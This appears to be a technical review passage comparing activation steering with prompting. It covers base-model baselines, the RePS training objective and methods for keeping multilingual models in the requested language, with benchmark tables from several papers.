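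An operator can get a cheerful reply from a base model by writing a prompt that such a reply would naturally continue. If the prompt shows three customer messages, each followed by a cheerful reply, and ends with a fourth message, the most likely continuation is another cheerful reply. A prompt without examples can have the same effect if it reads like the start of a suitable document, such as a web page introducing the friendliest replies a company sent last year. Prompts like these are the fair baselines for steering a base model, because comparing steering with a bare instruction mostly tests whether the model was trained to follow instructions.

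In-context examples can make a base model behave much like a chat model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that puts a few carefully written requests and answers before the user's request. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. One example took up 543 tokens, three 1,011 and eight 2,026.

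Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, got less favorable results for URIAL. It did worse than instruction tuning on MT-Bench, an established test of chat models, especially with more capable base models. Adding well-chosen examples narrowed the gap. The results also depended heavily on the decoding settings, which control how each token is chosen.

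### Early comparisons with a prompt

Much of the early evidence for steering comes from base models. In a 2024 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text and to continue movie reviews with the opposite sentiment. The final version used Llama-3.1-8B instead. The table includes the Llama results already described and adds the results for turning negative reviews positive.

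| Test | No intervention | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| OPT, positive reviews turned negative | 17.5% | 30.7% | 43.2% |
| OPT, negative reviews turned positive | 44.5% | 36.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama, negative reviews turned positive | 20.0% | 24.6% | 34.9% |

On OPT, the prompt made the text more toxic than no prompt did, and made negative reviews less likely to turn positive. This could happen if a base model treats a mention of toxicity as evidence of the document's topic.

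However, the OPT comparison was uneven. Turner and colleagues reused baseline figures, apparently including those for prompting, from an earlier paper that had sampled from all tokens, which produces more unusual text. For their own results, they sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held about 30% of the probability. In the toxicity test, the prompted text had a perplexity of 54.3, compared with 8.9 for unsteered and 13.8 for steered text. Two other methods from the earlier paper had perplexities of 51.7 and 56.6, so the difference in sampling probably explains most of the gap. It may also have affected the toxicity scores.

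In the final version, Turner and colleagues sampled from all tokens. With this change, the prompt helped in both directions and hardly changed perplexity. Steering still changed the sentiment more often but produced less fluent text. They also withdrew their earlier claim that steering was the best method available for these tasks.

PreADD, which uses only text and output probabilities, did about as well as steering. Like Zhang and colleagues' sliders, it amplifies the effect of an added piece of text. It turned 42.0% of positive reviews negative and 33.9% of negative reviews positive, compared with 39.5% and 34.9% for steering. Its perplexity was about 19 in both directions. This suggests that added text can change a base model's output in the intended way, although the effect of an ordinary prompt may be too weak.

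### Steering a base model to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering to study what reasoning training adds to a base model. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. They tested whether steering could make a base model solve mathematics problems as well as a reasoning model built from it.

They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its answers to about 12,000 questions. They then trained a very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 features, on the averages. Each feature corresponded to a kind of reasoning step, such as breaking down a problem or doing a calculation.

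They then gave the base model the reasoning model's text and looked for places where it would have produced a different next token. They grouped these places by the most active feature and trained a steering vector for each feature to make the base model produce the reasoning model's token. A small network trained along with the vectors sets the coefficient at each token.

When the combined system answers a question, both models process the text written so far. If they predict the same next token, the software writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add to the base model, and the steered base model chooses the token. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

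recovery = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for seven of the nine model pairs. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful answers, while distillation trains it to imitate answers from another model.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
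| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, recovery averaged about 76% for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, with steering at roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for the four distilled models, although weighting all three tests equally gives about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also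 mean their method for training the vectors failed to find good ones.

In one problem, the model had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1. The unsteered base model got it wrong. The steered model first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried the coefficients 8, −8 and 1 and found the correct answer, 17.

The vectors' directions mattered. On two of the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, average recovery was about 77% with the full method, compared with 20–28% when the software picked the kind of reasoning step at random. Random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

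The experiment is much weaker as a comparison with prompting, because the base model's prompt contained only a short request to answer the question, the question itself and "A:". Venhoff and colleagues kept it this simple so that any reasoning would come from the steering. This makes sense for studying what training adds, but a few worked solutions in the prompt might have closed some of the same gap.

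The base models' own scores suggest that the simple prompt limited their performance. Larger models in a series normally do better at mathematics, but on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 69.5%, below the 7-billion version's 71.5% and the 14-billion version's 77.3%. The method also needs the reasoning model at every token, so an operator who wanted correct answers could use that model instead.

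### How RePS trains a vector

Small instruction-tuned models offer indirect evidence about weak instruction followers. The most useful results come from RePS, the training method that Wu and colleagues also used to suppress concepts. One of its training pairs contains two answers to the question "What is a fixed asset?" The ordinary answer defines the term, while the other compares a fixed asset to a protein because the pair's concept is biochemical compounds.

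Each training step has four parts:

1. Add the vector w to the activations, multiplied by a randomly chosen coefficient, and calculate how probable each answer is.
2. Remove any positive component along w from the activations and calculate both probabilities again.
3. Score the vector by how strongly the model favors the concept answer in part 1 and the ordinary answer in part 2.
4. Adjust w to improve both scores.

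Let L(c) and L(o) be the average log-probability per token of the concept answer and the ordinary answer. The two scores are

D(add) = βL(c) − L(o)

D(remove) = L(o) − L(c)

and training minimizes

−log σ(D(add)) − log σ(D(remove))

where σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. The weight β is the ordinary answer's total log-probability minus the concept answer's, both measured without steering, or 1 if the difference is smaller than that. The removal score has a similar weight, omitted here because it is usually 1.

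If the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a total log-probability of −40 and the concept answer −100, β is 60. Raising L(c) by 0.1 then improves the first score by 6, while lowering L(o) by 0.1 improves it by only 0.1. Training therefore focuses on making the unlikely concept answer more probable. Wu and colleagues contrast this with BiPO, an earlier method that keeps the steered model close to the original. They suspect this closeness is why BiPO does badly at unusual targets, scoring 0.199 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model at layer 10.

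The random coefficients, from 2 to 20 for the Gemma-2 models, made the results less sensitive to the other training settings.

### Steering and prompting by model size

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench's task of working a concept into an answer. The table gives the overall scores out of 2. "Simple training" means training that only makes answers containing the concept more probable.

| Model | Prompting | RePS vector | Vector from simple training |
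|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.580 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 |

The RePS vector beat prompting only in the first row. Wu and colleagues also used RePS to train two more elaborate interventions, LoRA and LoReFT. On the 2B model, these scored 0.793 and 0.805 at layer 20, compared with 0.731 for prompting. Neither beat prompting on the larger models.

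From the first row to the last, the vector's score rises by 0.513 and prompting's by 0.849. Prompting's larger gain is consistent with larger models following instructions better. But the rows come from two model families with different tests. The Gemma-2 tests used 500 concepts per layer, while the Gemma-3 tests used 100 concepts and revised training data. Between the two Gemma-3 models, which had the same test, prompting gained 0.061 and the vector 0.039, a difference too small to show much.

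The limit on answer length also differed. Wu and colleagues set it at 128 tokens for the Gemma-2 models, as AxBench had done, and at 768 for the Gemma-3 models. They chose 768 because prompting scored highest at that length on average, and longer answers raised its score on almost every model they tried. Steering's lead of 0.058 on the smallest model might therefore shrink or disappear with longer answers, although steering might benefit from them too.

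All these models are instruction-tuned, so the results bear only indirectly on base models. Model size alone doesn't determine whether steering beats prompting either. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a steering vector applied at a few prompt tokens narrowly beat prompting on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a much larger model than Gemma-2-2B.

### Whether the advantage survives a better prompt

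*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trained steering vectors for Gemma-2-2B with a RePS-style objective. The vectors beat prompting on ordinary AxBench requests but not on long arithmetic problems.

| Method | Steering score on arithmetic problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | — | 79.0% |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 61.0% |
| Vector at every token | 0.70 | 5.6% |
| Vector at a few prompt tokens | 0.39 | 50.3% |

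The model was small enough that steering outperformed prompting on short requests, but it followed written requests for the concept well enough that prompting worked better on long ones. Weak instruction-following alone therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will outperform prompting.

The prompts in the RePS tests were written as in AxBench and were also not tailored to small models, while the steering vector was trained on 72 pairs of answers. Putting several of those answers in the prompt would show a small model what to do without relying on its ability to interpret an instruction. Neither the RePS tests nor the reasoning experiment compared steering with a prompt made from the vector's training examples.

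A prompt with examples would probably reduce steering's lead on base models, and might eliminate it. URIAL shows that a few examples can greatly change how a base model responds. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples and steering shift the same odds, and that steering had little further effect once the prompt contained many examples. But they tested an instruction-tuned model, so the size of the effect on base models is uncertain.

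The context space that examples use matters mostly for old base models. GPT-2-XL has a context window of only 1,024 tokens, and three URIAL examples would nearly fill it.

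## Keeping a multilingual model in the requested language

A user may write in Arabic and get an answer in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) call this language confusion in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. The whole answer can be in the wrong language, or just one line, such as an English closing line after three lines of Arabic. In the mildest cases only a word switches, as when the Chinese word 经验 replaces "experience" in an English sentence about the "user experience".

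Steering with a plain difference-in-means vector has worked much better than a simple instruction such as "Answer in German" at keeping a multilingual model in the requested language.

### Scoring language confusion

Marchisio and colleagues' Language Confusion Benchmark has 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In the monolingual part, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in it. In the cross-lingual part, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language. A language classifier checks each line of the answer. To find stray words, the software looks for English words in scripts such as Arabic, and for foreign characters in languages that use the Latin alphabet. A Spanish word in a French line therefore goes unnoticed. The scores are

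line pass rate = answers with no wrong line / all answers

word pass rate = answers with no wrong line and no stray word / answers with no wrong line

and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a wrong line, and 8 of the other 80 contain a stray word. The line pass rate is 80%, the word pass rate is 90% and the overall score is 84.7%. If only one answer in 100 is in Arabic, but that one has no stray words, the rates are 1% and 100%, and the overall score is 2%.

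These were some of the line pass rates in 2024:

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

The wording and setup of the prompt made a large difference. Command R passed 69% of the time when the request for a language was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean", and about 85% of the time when it was a separate instruction. For the base version of Command R, five worked examples raised the cross-lingual rate from 1.1% to 95.0%, although none of the examples was in the target language. For the instruction-tuned version, a single example raised the cross-lingual rate to 82.9% but cut the monolingual rate to 68.3%. Less random sampling also reduced stray words. A strong prompt baseline should therefore have a separate instruction,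 examples that suit the model, and conservative sampling.

### Why models drift

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, converted the activations after each layer into words while four large models wrote in languages other than English. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water" and "lake" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau" and "lac". English equivalents did not appear first for grammatical words such as "du". In Mandarin text, they appeared first for 71% of the words in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English, but for only 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

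Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that this way of reading activations is often inaccurate before the last few layers. But Schut and colleagues also found that steering vectors for topics such as animals worked better on non-English text when they came from English sentences than from sentences in the output language. This result is hard to explain unless the representations in the middle layers are closer to English.

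If a model first represents its answer in a form close to English, later layers have to convert it into the requested language, and the model may respond in English if that conversion fails. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) traced language confusion to failures of this kind in late layers and reduced it by editing a selected set of neurons.

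Instruction tuning can worsen a model's bias toward English. On six languages, the base version of Llama 3 70B passed Marchisio and colleagues' monolingual test 94.7% of the time, while the instruction-tuned version passed only 12.1% of the time. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the drop to instruction tuning that was mostly in English, and reproduced a milder version of the effect by tuning Command R's base model on English alone.

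### Language vectors from parallel text

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, make steering vectors from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. For each language l and each layer, they average the activations over all the sentences to get v(l). They then average v(l) over all the languages to get c, which represents what the sentences are about, and subtract it:

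r(l) = v(l) − c

Suppose the averages are (5, 2) for English, (2, 5) for French and (2, 2) for German. Then c is (3, 3), and the language vectors are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). If a user writes in French and wants an answer in German, we can add the German vector minus the French vector, which is (0, −3). This moves the activation from French toward German and leaves the first number unchanged, because its average is the same for both languages.

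The fixed version of the method, ReCoVeR, scales this difference to length 1 and adds it at every layer:

h' = h + α [r(target) − r(source)] / |r(target) − r(source)|

When the question and answer should be in the same language, ReCoVeR uses r(target) alone. The trained version, ReCoVeR+, adds a small learned correction, which can differ from token to token because it depends on the activation as well as both language vectors. Sterz and colleagues trained it on 4,400 requests and answers, which GPT-4o had translated into a mix of 18 languages.

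They tested three small instruction-tuned models on three benchmarks covering 18 languages. In the cross-lingual tests, the prompt always contained an explicit instruction, such as "Answer in German!", so the main results show what steering adds to a prompt. These are the line pass rates on the Language Confusion Benchmark:

| Model | Instruction | Instruction and five examples | Instruction and ReCoVeR | Instruction and ReCoVeR+ |
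|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0% | 94.3% | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 92.3% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8% | 76.1% | 94.5% | 96.6% |

Either kind of steering helped more than five examples did. The benefit was much larger on MultiQ, a set of factual questions, because the questions were in seven languages other than English. When asked in French to answer in German, the models often answered in French, so the wrong language is not always English. In the next table, each cell gives the line pass rate, then the percentage of questions answered correctly in the requested language.

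| Model | Instruction | Instruction and ReCoVeR | Instruction and ReCoVeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1, 16.6 | 93.7, 25.4 | 91.4, 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0, 27.8 | 88.1, 32.1 | 90.9, 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7, 17.9 | 76.1, 27.4 | 83.0, 29.4 |

Accuracy had to rise somewhat, because a right answer in the wrong language counts as a failure. With the fixed vector, Llama's line pass rate nearly tripled but its accuracy rose by only about half, so many of the answers that steering moved into the right language were wrong. Some of ReCoVeR+'s higher accuracy is probably unrelated to language. When Gemma only had to answer in the language of the question, ReCoVeR+ raised its accuracy from 38.5% to 47.4%, while its line pass rate rose by about one point. The 4,400 training answers may have made Gemma with ReCoVeR+ better at answering questions.

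Sterz and colleagues say their method largely preserves task performance, and an earlier steering method did much more damage in the same tests. But the fixed vector lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% when question and answer were in the same language. On translated multiple-choice questions, Llama's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, but such tests can miss damage to written answers. In one of their examples, the steered model's answer gives the right star, but in understandable though ungrammatical French.

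Steering alone kept Llama and Gemma in the target language more often than the instruction alone did. However, the instruction was always in the language of the question. Asking for German in German ("Antworte auf Deutsch!") might work better than asking for it in French, because the prompt would then contain some German.

### Against an instruction in the target language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) includes that prompt. The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages and tests whether a model can answer all of them in each language. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of answers in the target language and their relevance as judged by another model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the overall scores out of 100 were:

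| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 84.5 |
| Neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE features | 42.3 |

The size of this lead depends partly on a strange result for English, where both prompts scored 7.1. A model that always answered in the language of the question would score about 6, so the instruction to answer in English either failed almost completely or was missing. Excluding English, the average score across languages is 81.5 for the vector, 65.5 for the English instruction and 67.3 for the instruction in the target language. An operator could also test both instructions and keep the better one for each language, which would raise the prompt's average to 71.9, still almost ten points below the vector's.

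This result favors steering more strongly than most in this field, but it isn't conclusive because the steering methods ran at their best settings, while each prompt was a single short sentence after the question, with no examples.

The vector also scored far below the better instruction in several languages with less training text: 8.5 against 38.2 for Tibetan, 15.6 against 68.7 for Maltese, and 32.9 against 80.3 for Georgian. Prompting also scored higher for Kazakh, Swahili and Slovak. Steering can't supply a language the model barely learned, but the model could answer in Georgian when instructed to, so the Georgian vector itself was probably poor.

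### Why a simple vector works so well for language

Difference-in-means did far worse than prompting on AxBench, where the target was a concept such as programming errors. Language has several advantages as a target. Translations have the same meaning, so the subject matter cancels out of the vector. The vectors also reflect how closely languages are related. Sterz and colleagues found that those for Spanish and Portuguese were consistently among the most similar, with French and Italian close to them.

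Parallel text is plentiful, at least for the 200 languages in FLORES-200, so researchers don't have to invent examples of the target language. Language also affects almost every word of an answer, so adding the same steering vector at every token is less of a disadvantage than it is for sycophancy, where an instruction acts mainly at a few tokens.

A classifier can check the output's language in a fraction of a second, which makes it practical to test many layers and coefficients. The same check also helps with competing methods, such as *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), which favors tokens in the requested language during generation, and *TLPO* (2026), which trains the model to avoid language confusion.

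### Shifting an activation no further than necessary

A fixed vector pushes just as hard on an activation that already points toward the right language. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, avoid this with a method from optimal control, the mathematics of guiding a system with the least effort. At each layer they train a linear probe w to tell the source language from the target language. The dot product h · w gives the probe's log-odds that the activation belongs to the target language. If the operator wants log-odds of at least z and the activation falls short, the smallest sufficient change is

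h' = h + [(z − h · w) / (w · w)] w

The method doesn't change an activation that already meets the requirement. Suppose w is (1, 1) and z is 4. An activation of (1, −3) has log-odds of −2, so the method adds 3w and gets (4, 0). An activation of (5, 1) has log-odds of 6 and doesn't change. The geometry is the same as in removing a concept's direction, but the stopping point is different.

The smallest sufficient shift can still be large. The setting that worked best for most models capped the probe's probability for the source language at one in 100 million, which corresponds to a z of about 18.4.

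Michaelov and colleagues had eight models write the last sentence of short stories in a different language from the rest, using English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. A sentence passed only if it was in the target language, was closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, and was not unusually improbable as text in that language. Their method beat difference-in-means on five models, roughly tied on one and lost on two. It still won on the same five when it used one setting for all models and difference-in-means had its layer tuned for each model.

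The study has no prompt baseline. Michaelov and colleagues left out language instructions so that the models' ability to follow them wouldn't affect the comparison. The method also depends on the probe, and accurate probes can steer badly, as they did on AxBench. Steering could switch EuroLLM into English from any of the other languages, for example, but from English only into Spanish. A probe that separates English from Hindi may put many other languages on the Hindi side, so crossing the boundary doesn't guarantee Hindi output.

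### Using SAE features to time the steering

In CLaS-Bench, vectors built from SAE features scored about half as high as plain vectors. Deng and colleagues used such features more successfully, looking for ones whose average activation was much higher in one language than in the others. Removing the top two features for a language hurt the model's predictions in that language far more than in the others. The features also respond to context. A French noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after a Spanish phrase than alone.

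Deng and colleagues used these features to decide where to steer, adding a difference-in-means vector at a token only if the features for the language being steered away from were active there. They tested three models on continuing a text in another language and reported results for nine languages per model. The conditional vector, applied at three layers, succeeded more often than a plain vector at one layer in 21 of the 27 cases, and it usually did less damage to predictions in other languages. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rate rose from 82.2% to 96.2% for Spanish but fell from 79.5% to 77.0% for Chinese. They did not compare either method with prompting.

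SAE vectors may be weak partly because the autoencoders are trained mostly on English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained them on text in many languages. This improved both language control and text quality on Gemma-2-9B, with smaller and less consistent gains on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper compared these SAEs with other SAEs, so the results don't show whether they would match a plain vector or a good prompt.

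### Worked examples in the wrong language

Operators often have worked examples in English but users who write in other languages. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tested whether a steering vector could make up for this mismatch. They put six English examples before a question in another language and added the vector for that language, in most cases only to the examples' tokens. They measured whether the model answered correctly, not which language it used. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

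| Test | English examples | English examples, steered | Examples in the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (math problems) | 61.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| MSVAMP (arithmetic) | 65.8% | 68.6% | 70.1% |

Steering recovered most of the difference, but examples in the user's language still did better on average. Having the model translate the English examples first scored 66.1% on the math problems, matching steering, but used 324 extra tokens per question. The ranking varies, since a larger Qwen model did slightly better with steering than with translated examples on one of the three tests.

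Most of the gain comes from the vector's direction. The right language's vector raised accuracy on the math problems by 4.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the vector of the most similar other language and 1.4 for random vectors of the same length.

### Whether current models still need the help

Large commercial models now rarely stray from the requested language when it is widely used. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write long texts in 141 languages. All five were close to perfect in the languages with the most training data, and they differed little from one another in languages with a moderate amount. Clear failures appeared in the languages with the least data, where the models usually wrote in the wrong language instead of refusing. A model's own account of which languages it supports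 is unreliable, since Llama 4 Maverick listed from 1 to 183 depending on how the question was worded.

Prompts that mix languages still cause problems for small models. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added distracting text in a second language to factual questions and found that Llama-3.1-8B switched into the wrong script when the distractor was in Hindi. The strongest multilingual model of the five tested was the most vulnerable, perhaps because a model can only switch into a language it can write fluently.

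Steering is therefore most useful with small open models in well-supported languages, particularly when the question isn't in English. It is less promising for the languages in which the best models still fail, because the vectors in CLaS-Bench were also weakest in languages with little training text.

A single prompt, "Answer in the user's language", works for every user, while steering also needs software that detects the language of each request and loads the matching vector. Detection is harder when users mix languages in one message without saying which they want in the reply, a case that *OLA* (2026) treats as a separate source of wrong-language answers. If the software guessed wrong, the vector would hold the model to the wrong language.
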